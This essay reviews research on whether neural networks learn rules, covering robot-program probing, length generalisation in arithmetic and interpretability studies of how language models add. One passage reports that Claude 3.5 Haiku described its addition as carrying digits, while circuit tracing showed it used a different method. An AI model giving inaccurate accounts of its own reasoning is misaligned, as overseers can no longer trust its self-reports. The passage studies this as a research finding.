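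They trained a transformer with 350 million weights on 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands. Before each program, the text showed five starting grids and the grids that the program turned them into, but never the states in between. Given five new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a program that worked for all five 92.4% of the time.

Jin and Rinard then tested whether the model kept track of the robot while writing a program. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the language model's hidden state after each command. A probe with two hidden layers averaged 82.3% accuracy across these three features. In the second half of the language model's training, the probe's accuracy rose almost in step with the model's ability to write correct programs.

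The model can't simply have recalled these states from its training data. The training programs all had at least six commands, so the text never included the result of a shorter program. Yet the probe predicted the robot's position about as well after five commands (74.9%) as after six (73.6%).

A serious objection to all such results is that the probe may work out the robot's state itself. Suppose the hidden state contains only the starting grid and a list of the commands so far. The probe trains on the correct intermediate states, so it could learn to carry out the commands and report where the robot ends up, especially if it is a powerful probe. Its success would then show that the probe, rather than the language model, had learned what the commands do.

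Jin and Rinard describe a method from Hewitt and Liang (2019) that controls for this by training a second probe on random labels. If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, the first probe's success is weak evidence about the network. But random labels would also destroy the structure of a program, in which each command acts on the result of the one before. Jin and Rinard instead kept the programs and changed what the commands meant. They swapped left and right in one version, and in the other gave all five commands new meanings, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left.

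They ran the same programs with the new meanings, recorded where the robot went, and trained new probes to predict these states from the original hidden states. They did not change the language model. If its hidden states contained only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. If they contained the robot's actual state, the new probe would have to translate that state into a different one, which would be harder.

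| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents more than a list of commands. The largest drops are less convincing because, with all five meanings changed, four of the commands turn the robot instead of two, which makes its direction harder to work out even for a probe that has a perfect list of the commands. Swapping left and right is a fairer comparison because the robot's path is a mirror image, apart from obstacles. With that swap, the drop is 5.9 percentage points for the linear probe and only 1.7 for the most powerful one. A powerful probe can therefore read much of the same information from the hidden states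 for a meaning that the model never learned.

Even the smaller drop could have another explanation. The text before each program includes the final grids, which show where the robot should end up under the original meanings. A hidden state that merely recorded this text would still give a probe clues to the true path but not to the swapped one. The control therefore makes it less likely that the probe works out the whole path itself, but it doesn't fully rule out that the hidden state only records the text instead of modelling the commands.

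Jin and Rinard also suggest that the model encodes what it is about to write, because probes could predict the robot's state one or two commands ahead. The evidence is weak. Only one of the six probe results beat a simple baseline that takes the robot's true current state and assumes it won't change, with 77.3% against 75.6%.

Finding information in a model with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. The transplants by Grant and colleagues changed both a network's internal activity and its answers, whereas Jin and Rinard's intervention changed only the meanings the probe was trained to learn. Li and colleagues (2023), whose work Jin and Rinard summarise, used probes to edit the board position represented inside a transformer trained on transcripts of Othello games. The transformer's subsequent moves were consistent with the edited board, which is stronger evidence that it was using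 its representation of the game.

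## What happens when the numbers get longer?

Someone who can add 47 and 38 on paper can also add two forty-digit numbers, because the method is the same in every column: add the two digits and any carry, write down the last digit of the result, and carry the rest. Researchers call it *length generalisation* when a network succeeds on inputs longer than any it was trained on. This is a harder test than held-out pairs, because a network can get held-out pairs right without having learned to repeat the same step for any number of columns.

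A random held-out test can be very easy to pass, as Shintani (2026) shows in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*. Each column in an addition has only 200 possible cases, with ten digits on top, ten below, and either a carry coming in or none. Shintani held out a random fifth of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A simple program that recorded the column cases in the other sums and reused them got every held-out sum right. The same 200 cases are enough to add hundred-digit numbers. If a network masters two-digit sums but fails on three-digit ones, the reason can't be that column cases were missing from its training.

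### Early failures

In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs, other recurrent networks and a transformer on school mathematics questions written as text, with two million questions of each type. The transformer averaged 76% on new questions of the same difficulty. On questions that went beyond training in some way, such as larger numbers or more of them, it averaged 50%, and the best recurrent network averaged 43%. The two tests covered different mixtures of questions, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much accuracy falls outside the training range.

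The models did well when they had to add or subtract larger numbers than in training, but failed completely when they had to add more numbers than in training. Both the LSTM and the transformer could add six 1s but gave 6 as the answer for seven 1s, even though training had included sums of up to ten numbers and the models could work out −34 + 53 − 936 − 297 + 162 − 242 − 128. Saxton and colleagues had no good explanation, but guessed that the models add up parts of the sum and use the differences between the numbers to keep track of the parts, which is impossible when all the numbers are the same.

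In *Investigating the Limitations of the Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) trained four sizes of T5, a family of language models already trained on text, to add numbers with up to 50 digits. To help the models keep track of columns, they labelled every digit with its power of ten, so 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". Most of the test numbers had 60 digits.

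| Number of weights | Trained up to 60 digits | Trained up to 50 digits, first digit of answer first | Trained up to 50 digits, last digit of answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 99.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 220 million | 100% | 86.2% | 0% |
| 770 million | 99.9% | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 100% | 98.8% | 97.4% |

When Nogueira and colleagues trained the three larger models on numbers of up to 15 digits, all three scored zero at 20 digits, even the largest, which looks as though it had learned to add. Extra data didn't help the 770-million-weight model, which was trained on numbers of up to 30 digits and scored between 20% and 50% at 60 digits whether it had 100,000 examples or 10 million. The researchers concluded that no model of any size had learned an addition rule that was independent of length.

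Some of the errors had little to do with adding. A model trained on 30-digit numbers would start a 60-digit answer with the correct labels, from 10e60 down to 10e38, then skip ten digits and continue from 10e27 to the end.

### A rule that isn't addition

A network's wrong answers can also follow a rule. For *It Ain't That Bad*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer transformer on 10,000 sums of three-digit numbers, about 1% of all such sums. They padded every number with zeros to five digits, so 349 became 00349. The network got almost all the held-out three-digit sums right, but none of the sums with longer numbers.

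Take 1,234 + 2,345. The right answer is 3,579, but the network gives 579, which is 234 + 345. It ignores the thousands digits. The function it computes is

f(a, b) = (a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000)

where a mod 1000 is simply the last three digits of a. This is different from addition modulo 1000, because the network doesn't wrap its answer round. For 1,349 + 2,705 it adds 349 and 705 and gives 1,054, whereas addition modulo 1000 would give 54. Xu and colleagues compared the network with this formula on all 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000 and report that the two were identical. A network trained to multiply behaved the same way, and gave 128 × 256 as its answer to 3,128 × 4,256.

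Two further experiments suggest that the problem was the network ignoring any column that never varied in training, rather than length itself. When every training number ended in 0, the trained network ignored the last digit of its test numbers. When the tens digit was always 0 in training, it ignored the tens digit. The training data also had no examples of what a 1 in the thousands column should do, much as training never fits the embedding of a number that doesn't appear in it.

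The formula is a rule the network learned from 10,000 examples. The network's answers matched it exactly in 100 million cases, which no table of training sums could explain. The formula isn't addition, but it gives the same answer as addition for every three-digit sum, so no test on those sums could have distinguished the two. In the terms used here, the network may well have learned the rule for addition up to 999, though nobody examined how it computes those sums. Its procedure for larger numbers is a shortcut.

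Xu and colleagues found the same behaviour in three sizes of network and suggest that it may extend to large language models. That is a large extrapolation, because all three networks were small and ordinary text contains numbers of many lengths, so a language model has seen digits other than 0 in the thousands place.

Shintani's own network was a very small transformer, with one layer and 16 numbers in each embedding. It was trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written in the form 49+07=056, and got 92% of them right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. The network had learned what to do with digits at particular places in the text, and the extra zeros moved those digits.

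Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the second one to 44%, but accuracy on genuine three-digit sums stayed at or near zero. In the answer to a two-digit sum, the hundreds digit is 0 or 1, depending only on whether there was a carry, and the network kept treating it that way when there were hundreds to add. Shintani then trained the network on examples aimed at this mistake. It came to favour the correct hundreds digit, but still got no more than 4.5% of three-digit sums entirely right. Another round of targeted examples taught it to combine the correct lower digits with the correct upper ones, which raised this to between 54% and 70%.

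Both of these experiments began with training numbers of a single length, which is about the least informative training possible. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to count from one number to another. Networks trained on sequences of every length up to 50 counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100, but those trained on only one length didn't generalise at all. Every number the networks had to write had appeared in training, so only the length of the sequence was new.

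### What the remedies supply

Addition is harder than counting, and Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary transformers did no better than chance on sums only slightly longer than those in training. Researchers have since got transformers to add much longer numbers, but each method gives the transformer part of the solution.

| Remedy | What the network no longer has to work out |
|---|---|
| Writing the answer from the last digit to the first | How to foresee all the carries before writing anything |
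| Giving matching digits the same label or position code | Which digits belong in the same column |
| Writing out intermediate steps | Where to keep results that it needs later |
| Running the same layers repeatedly | That one step applies again and again |

The order of digits matters because of carries. The first digit of 444,444,445 + 555,555,555 depends on a carry that passes through all nine columns. A network that writes the last digit first needs only two digits and one carry at each step. But this order isn't enough by itself, since the smaller T5 models did worse with it at 60 digits.

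Most of the progress has come from helping the model line up digits with the same place value. A transformer needs information about where each token is, usually its position counted from the start of the text, so the units digits of two numbers get unrelated positions. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) replaced these positions with *Abacus embeddings*. They wrote each number with its last digit first and restarted the count for each number, so all the units digits share one position code, all the tens digits another, and so on.

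If the count always started at 1, the codes for longer numbers would go untrained. In training, McLeish and colleagues started it at a random point between 1 and 100, so the digits of a three-digit number might get codes 57, 58 and 59. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their networks got up to 99% of 100-digit sums exactly right and could add numbers of 120 digits, six times the training length. The best earlier method had managed two and a half times. McLeish and colleagues acknowledge that the codes can't work beyond the positions that appeared in training, which end at about 120 with these settings.

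*Position Coupling* (2024) uses a similar idea and reports near-perfect addition of 200-digit numbers after training on up to 30 digits. It also proves that a transformer with one layer and two attention heads can do addition if matching digits share a position code, and that the length of the numbers it can handle grows exponentially with the size of its embeddings. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. But it does suggest that finding the right column is harder for a transformer than carrying.

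Recurrence also helps. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes networks that pass their input through the same layers as many times as the problem requires, which suits a method that repeats one step in every column. McLeish and colleagues combined repeated layers with Abacus embeddings and fed the original input back in at every pass. Average accuracy on sums longer than those in training rose from 92.9% to 99.1%.

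Writing out intermediate steps can also help networks handle longer inputs. One example is *parity*, the task of determining whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't work through an arbitrarily long string one symbol at a time before answering. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to write "odd" or "even" (as − or +) after each 1, so each written symbol took only one small step to compute. Most networks trained on strings of more than 35 symbols then answered perfectly on strings of 50.

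At the far end of this range, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Symbolic Operations*, wrote the rules for addition and other tasks directly into the weights of small networks and attached these to language models. Such a system is accurate on long sums, but it has not learned to add. Abacus embeddings give a network much less help. They show it how the digits line up, as teachers do for children, but it still has to learn the facts about digits and carries. Such a network has learned to add numbers whose digits somebody has already lined up.

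### Which rules do transformers learn?

Zhou and colleagues offer a general account of why counting extends to longer inputs and addition usually doesn't. Their account uses RASP, a programming language in which each line describes something a transformer layer can do. RASP has no loops, since a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Zhou and colleagues define a restricted version, *RASP-L*, which leaves out operations that seem hard to learn. For instance, a RASP-L program can check whether one position comes before another or move to the next position, but it can't divide a position by two to find the middle of the text.

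The *RASP-L conjecture* is that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to do the task at every length. A short RASP-L program must exist for the task. The training data must also be varied enough that no shorter program fits the data but fails on longer inputs. The conjecture is based on the idea that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data.

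The conjecture matched the results on seven tasks. Transformers generalised on the four that have short programs: counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol, and copying a string with no repeated symbols. They failed on addition, parity, and copying a string with many repeats. The conjecture also accounts for Xu and colleagues' network. That network violates the third condition because a program that ignores the thousands column fits three-digit sums perfectly.

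Zhou and colleagues also tested addition, labelling digits in the same column with the same letter. The networks generalised to longer random sums whether they wrote the first or last digit of the answer first. But random sums rarely contain long carries. On sums such as 381 + 619, where the carry runs through every column, networks that wrote the last digit first still generalised, and most of those trained on more than 40 digits made no errors at 50 digits. Networks that wrote the first digit first failed completely. Writing the answer in that order requires a much longer program, and the training data rarely ruled out shorter ones. When the researchers trained on carries of every length, the networks that wrote the first digit first generalised too.

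Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a way to predict behaviour and don't claim that the trained weights implement the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) goes further and doubts that a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations together and may not find the right one. Another problem is that a task counts as hard when nobody has found a short program for it, which depends partly on how thoroughly people have searched. Chance also matters more than the conjecture suggests. McLeish and colleagues cite a later study in which some networks with labelled digits were nearly perfect at 100 digits, while others that differed only in their random seeds scored 0% at 90.

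### Recent results

Length is still a problem for transformers in 2026. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) says that generalising to much longer inputs is hard to achieve reliably, even with careful tuning, though it seems possible in some cases with recurrent networks. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) still treats adding binary numbers of 20 to 60 digits, after training on fewer than 20, as a serious test. It notes that ordinary transformers struggle with this unless the digits are labelled.

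He and Wu (2027) made the broadest recent comparison in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*. They trained networks on inputs of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500, using fifteen tasks that included parity, reversing a string, sorting and binary addition. They then looked at the runs in which a network got at least 99% right on new inputs close to 40 symbols long.

| Type of network | Runs that fitted the training lengths | Runs that averaged at least 99% at 41 to 500 |
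|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 19 | 0 |
| LSTM | 19 | 12 |
| He and Wu's machine | 30 | 27 |

All 12 successful LSTM runs were on tasks like parity, where a network needs to remember only a fixed amount however long the input is. The transformers had five layers and either a standard position code or no position code. They didn't have labelled digits, Abacus embeddings or written working, so the zero for transformers applies to plain ones and doesn't contradict the results with 100-digit sums.

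He and Wu explain the difference by what information a network uses to choose its next step. For example, one way to reverse a string is to store each symbol under its position and look up the position needed, but a string of 41 symbols then includes a position that never occurred in training. Another way is to keep a counter that goes up by one for each symbol received and down by one for each symbol written. At each step, the network retrieves the symbol that arrived when the counter last had its present value. This method uses only whether two counter values match, not the values themselves, so a longer string introduces nothing new.

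He and Wu's machine works in the second way because they built its memory like that. Training supplied only the *controller*, the part that decides how to move the counters and what to write. After training on binary sums of up to ten symbols, the machine followed a rule that matched addition on those sums but not on longer ones. He and Wu call this rule a "quus", after a philosopher's example. After training on sums of up to twenty symbols, the machine got between 99.2% and 100% of sums of two 100-digit binary numbers exactly right.

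*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two transformers that store numbers to a fixed precision agree on every string up to a certain length, they agree on all longer strings too. This is because such transformers have a limited range of behaviour, all of which appears on strings up to that length. If one of them is correct at every length, the other must be too. The guarantee requires agreement on every string up to that length, so testing a sample of sums isn't enough.

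### No rule, or a rule with limited reach?

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) treats failures on longer numbers as evidence that a model is "completely failing to understand addition". It argues that a child who understands addition doesn't sometimes answer 5 to 2 + 2. It also says that earlier remedies extend the range only two- or threefold, which overlooks the sixfold increases of 2024.

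Failing at longer sums doesn't by itself show that a network hasn't learned the rule. Most people who can add would make mistakes in a hundred-digit sum, and many would fail at an eight-digit sum in their heads. We still say they can add, because they succeed when they have paper, which gives them somewhere to keep the digits and carries but no new knowledge of addition. A comparable test for a network would remove the suspected obstacle without further training and check whether the network can then do longer problems.

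He and Wu ran a test of this kind on reversing strings. Their machine's counters return to 0 after a fixed number of steps, and they replaced the counters in a trained machine with ones that had a different range. With counters that repeat after 60 steps, the machine confuses symbols 60 places apart, so on a random string of 100 binary digits it should get the first 60 answers right and half of the other 40, or 80% overall. Measured accuracy closely matched predictions like this. With counters that repeat after about a million steps, the same controller reversed strings of a million symbols without an error. The controller had therefore already learned the rule, and the failures on long strings came from the memory.

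The remedies for addition show that transformers can learn to add when somebody aligns the digits. They don't show what the networks that failed had learned, because researchers trained new networks with the better position codes. Shintani's experiments come closer to showing this. If the unfamiliar layout had been the only obstacle, the network should have got three-digit sums right once it could read the layout. Its accuracy stayed at or near zero, so it had no general method that only needed the right format.

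Researchers can also use short inputs to look for signs that a machine will fail on long ones. He and Wu gave some machines an extra input that counted the steps so far, then falsified the count on short inputs, so that a string of about 40 symbols came with step numbers from much longer strings. On three tasks, including reversal, almost no answers changed, and those machines were still exact at length 500. On modular arithmetic, between 33% and 55% of the answers changed, and accuracy at length 500 fell to between 29% and 67%. The modular arithmetic machines had all fitted the lengths they were trained on, but they had come to depend on the step count, which has nothing to do with the rule.

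## Do large language models add by one rule or by many rules of thumb?

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, where some numbers are much more common than others, while small networks trained only on arithmetic get a clean, evenly spread set of sums. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so many of them may have appeared in a large model's training data. This makes the shortcut view more plausible here than it is for modular addition.

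### Accuracy and frequency

*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022) compared the accuracy of three language models with how often each number appeared in their public training text. The largest model, GPT-J, has 6 billion weights. After two worked examples, it got 80.6% of sums of two numbers below 100 right, but only 25.5% of products. Accuracy was higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the rarest tenth, by 69 percentage points for multiplication and 29 for addition. For example, 24 is more common than 23, and GPT-J correctly gave 432 for 24 × 18 but gave 462 instead of 414 for 23 × 18.

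The simplest explanation, that GPT-J had memorised the common sums, can't fully explain why its accuracy followed frequency. Razeghi and colleagues removed the combinations of two numbers and an answer with an accuracy above 85%, which they took to be the ones the model had most probably memorised. Accuracy on the rest still followed frequency. Poor embeddings are an unlikely cause, because even the rarest numbers in the test appeared millions of times in the training text.

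They don't claim that familiarity caused the gap, and an obvious alternative is that common numbers are easier to multiply. Common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 or 20 is easier than multiplying by 67 with almost any method. The gap also vanished when GPT-J converted decades to years, a very easy task that only required putting a 0 on the end. With 16 examples, it got every answer right. The results show that GPT-J was unreliable at multiplication and better with familiar numbers, but they provide little evidence about how it added.

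### Memorising can be the harder option

Maltoni and Ferrara (2024) trained their own small models in *Arithmetic with language models* so they could control the training data. Their main network was a transformer with about 700,000 weights. It received two numbers from 0 to 127, each as seven binary digits with the last digit first, and output their sum or product. It trained on three quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs.

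Maltoni and Ferrara's network learned addition in fewer than 50 passes through the data and multiplication in about 250, and its accuracy on held-out pairs rose together with its training accuracy. They then gave the network random answers, which it could only memorise. It reproduced only 87.8% of them after 1,000 passes, so memorising was much harder for this network than computing. Networks that grok modular addition memorise their training examples before they generalise, but they receive numbers as arbitrary labels, which carry less information about the numbers than binary digits do.

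Maltoni and Ferrara also kept a solid block of 4,096 pairs out of training, choosing the block in two ways. The network got 100% of the held-out additions right when the pairs in the block had similar strings of digits, but 93.7% when both numbers in every pair were between 32 and 95. Maltoni and Ferrara conclude that the network converts digits into quantities, calculates with the quantities by something like curve-fitting, and converts the result back into digits. A network that added column by column shouldn't have trouble with a missing range of quantities, because binary addition has only eight column cases and all of them occur outside the block.

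A weak point in this argument is that a network that relied on familiar combinations of digits would also have trouble with the held-out block, even if it never represented a quantity. The numbers from 32 to 95 are exactly those whose first two binary digits differ, so holding them out also removes four of the 16 possible combinations of leading digits.

Their better evidence comes from changing the network. They erased the directions in its middle layers that a simple probe could use to predict the size of the sum. Accuracy on addition fell from 100% to 0.13%, while erasing the same number of random directions did no harm. The network clearly relied on something in those directions, but it may have been the digits rather than the size. The size of a binary number is a weighted total of its digits, so erasing the size could also damage the digits.

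### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues make the strongest case that large language models use rules of thumb. They looked inside four models, including GPT-J, that had received no special training in arithmetic. Their main example is Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights and represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token. They used only problems with one-token answers, so the model couldn't write out any working.

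To find which parts of the model matter for arithmetic, the researchers gave it one problem, such as 226 − 68, and replaced the activity of one part at a time with that part's activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. They then checked whether the right answer to the first problem became less probable. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. When they replaced the activity of everything outside this circuit with its average, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the right answer.

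About 200 units (1.5%) in each of those MLP layers were enough to produce correct answers. Each unit's input weights determine which problems activate it, and its output weights raise or lower the scores of particular answers. For example, one unit in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when one of the numbers in the problem is even or falls within a certain range.

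No single unit has to identify the answer. Suppose that for 226 − 68, some units raise the score of every number from 150 to 180, others do so for 140 to 165, and others for all numbers ending in 8. Only 158 gets all three increases, so it has the highest score.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important units to a rule of thumb of this kind. They drew up the list of rules by looking at the units, and they accept that the list may reflect human ideas about arithmetic more than the model's workings. Switching units off gives firmer evidence. When they disabled all the units that followed one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, they chose units that matched each problem, and disabling 25 of them per layer brought accuracy close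 to zero.

The researchers call this method a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums. No part of the method resembles working through columns and carrying. Roughly 45% of the important units for each operation matter only for that operation, so the models don't use a single procedure for all arithmetic. Pythia-6.9B built up its rules of thumb gradually over training, with no sign of a better method taking over as happens in grokking. However, the earliest version the researchers examined was already good at arithmetic, so they could have missed an earlier change.

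In a small sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems the model got wrong matched more of its rules of thumb, on average, than the problems it got right. This fits the shortcut view less well, because if mistakes came from gaps in the rules of thumb, the problems it got wrong should match fewer of them. The matching units also raised the score of the right answer slightly less on the problems it got wrong. The errors therefore seem to come from rules of thumb that apply but contribute too weakly, rather than from problems that none of them covers.

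### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about some of the same models. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99, and argue that the models do this by rotation, as small networks do in modular addition.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, these models represent each number as a point on a *helix*, a shape like a spiral staircase. A helix combines a circle with a straight line, and here there are four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In symbols, they model the hidden state for the number a as

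helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The bracket contains nine quantities, one for the line and two for each circle, and C is a grid of weights that they fitted to the model. To add two numbers, the model has to add their angles on every circle. For 36 + 59, it works out like this:

| Circle repeats every | Turn for 36 | Turn for 59 | Turn for the sum | What this says about the answer |
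|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1, the same as 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 15/10, the same as 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | It is 95 or 195 |

The line then separates 95 from 195. In principle, the line alone could give the whole sum, but it would have to be extremely precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's numbers and tried adding along it. The fit was very close, but they got less than 20% of sums below 100 right, compared with over 80% for GPT-J.

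To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the hidden state at that position with the point on the helix for the right number. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, close to the 8.34 from inserting the model's real hidden state. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the other 20%. This is good evidence of learned structure, because the researchers could predict a number's hidden state from those of other numbers.

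The helix also helps to explain GPT-J's mistakes. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common in sums that needed a carry, so a missed carry is probably not the cause. On the helix, 85 and 95 are at the same point on the circles for 2, 5 and 10, and only 36° apart on the circle for 100. If we score answers by cosine, as in modular addition, and count the four circles equally, the right answer scores 4, an answer that is off by 10 scores 3.81, and an answer that is off by 1 scores 1.12. A little noise is therefore much more likely to produce an error of 10 than an error of 1.

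The account is weakest on the addition itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for a and b in earlier layers and a helix for a + b in later ones, but they couldn't isolate the step that turns the first two into the third. They suggest that the model multiplies sines and cosines, as in the clock algorithm. The evidence that small networks use that algorithm has since weakened, so their suggestion needs its own evidence.

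The helix for the sum also explains less of what happens in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, although Llama got 98.0% of the sums right and GPT-J got 80.5%. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be only one of several methods a model combines.

### Two pathways for 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that their company, Anthropic, released in October 2024. Following the method in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers. The substitute is easier to interpret because it is made of *features*, each of which tends to be active for one recognisable kind of input. They could then trace which features activate which others, and test the result by suppressing features in the original model.

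The sum goes through two pathways at the same time:

| Stage | Rough pathway | Last-digit pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 59 | Add something near 57 | Add something that ends in 9 |
| Combining it with 36 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, and 95 is the closest to 92, so combining the two results gives the right answer. This works whenever the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. The last-digit pathway uses something like the table of one-digit sums that children memorise, but the model never carries the 1. If the estimate were off by a little more than 5, the answer would be wrong by exactly 10, which is GPT-J's usual mistake.

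When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again with this conversation as the input and found the same features as before, so the model's account was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned its own way of adding during training. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of whether it uses the school method, or any method at all.

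The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes was due to end, at minute 45. It was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Memorised sums would be of little use here, because nothing in the text indicates that numbers should be added. The model seems to have one mechanism for adding last digits, which it uses wherever it needs to add.

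This is a detailed study of a few examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying results on only about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and even then its traces leave out most of what the model does. They can't say how the model recognises that a journal reference calls for addition.

### Do the findings conflict?

These accounts have more in common than their conclusions suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark agree with Nikankin and colleagues that attention heads bring the numbers together, that later MLP layers do most of the calculating, and that only about 1% of the units are essential. A unit that follows the circle for 10 responds to certain last digits, so it is a rule of thumb when viewed alone and part of the helix when viewed with the others. A unit that favours answers from 150 to 180 gives a rough estimate, like one of the pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

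A factual disagreement remains about how much the circles explain. Nikankin and colleagues regard them as one part of a more varied mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark concede that some of the important units in Llama look unlike anything they found in GPT-J. The helix may therefore explain most of how one model adds but less of how another does.

Whether many rules of thumb amount to a rule depends on how they combine. A model with a separate trick for each part of the addition table could score well without having learned anything general. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, both pathways contribute to the same sum. Each gives only partial information, but an exact last digit and an estimate within 5 always determine the sum. A model that could supply both for every sum below 200 would have learned addition over that range, in the sense used here, even though no single part of it adds.

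The two-pathway method is harder to use on long numbers. For two nine-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be within 5 of a total of around a billion, which is nearly as hard as doing the sum. Adding in short blocks of digits would avoid this, but only if the model carried between blocks. The single-step method found in these models may therefore be a rule that works for short numbers but not for long ones. GPT-J gets a fifth of even the short sums wrong, but its errors look more like a good method carried out imprecisely than like missing entries in a table.

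### Changing the symbols

Sceptics have also tested for a rule by changing the notation. Yan and colleagues' models failed with unfamiliar symbols, but they had to handle a code they hadn't met in training. *Addition in Four Movements* reports that models good at ordinary addition have also given different answers to A + B and B + A. This failure is harder to explain away, because swapping the numbers requires no new code. We would expect it if a model's partial rules treat the two positions separately and don't always produce matching results.

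*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) avoids the problem of the unfamiliar code by training the models on it. After further training on addition with letters in place of digits, Llama models got close to 100% of the training sums right, but their performance on test sums differed noticeably from their performance with ordinary digits. The researchers also trained Llama 2 7B to add in base 9, where 388 + 1 is 400 because there is no digit 9. It still failed in one region of the test sums, and one of its errors suggested that it was treating 388 and 400 as 12 apart, as they are in base 10.

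This is better evidence of a shortcut than Yan and colleagues' result, because the model had practised the notation. But it may show only that the model's arithmetic is tied to base 10. The circles for 2, 5, 10 and 100 would be just as unhelpful in base 9, where the last digit repeats every nine numbers. A person who learned times tables and carrying in base 10 also makes mistakes in base 9 at first, even though they did more than memorise sums.

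Razeghi and colleagues replaced the plus sign with # and gave GPT-J examples from which it could work out that # meant addition. Its best score was 21.8%, with four examples, although it got 86.2% right when the question used the word "plus". GPT-J could evidently add most of these numbers, but it failed to work out what to do with them. *Semantic Deception* examines a related difficulty in more recent models by embedding simple additions in increasingly distracting contexts. These tests help show when a model will apply its arithmetic, but they are indirect evidence about how the arithmetic works.

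### Why better mathematics doesn't reveal the method

The models whose addition researchers traced in these studies date from 2021 to 2024, and the leading models of 2026 are far better at mathematics, so failures such as GPT-J's don't show what current models can do. We also can't infer how current models add from their success, because a model can now reach an answer in several ways. It may produce the answer in a single step, as in the studies above. It may write out its working, so that each step requires only one small sum and perhaps a carry. Or it may write a program or call a calculator, in which case a correct answer shows only that the model entered the right sum.

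If a model writes its working before the answer, the written steps may be part of the calculation, because digits and carries already in the text can affect what comes next. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation, by contrast, came after its answer. One way to test whether the written steps are part of the calculation is to change a carry in the working and check whether the answer changes.

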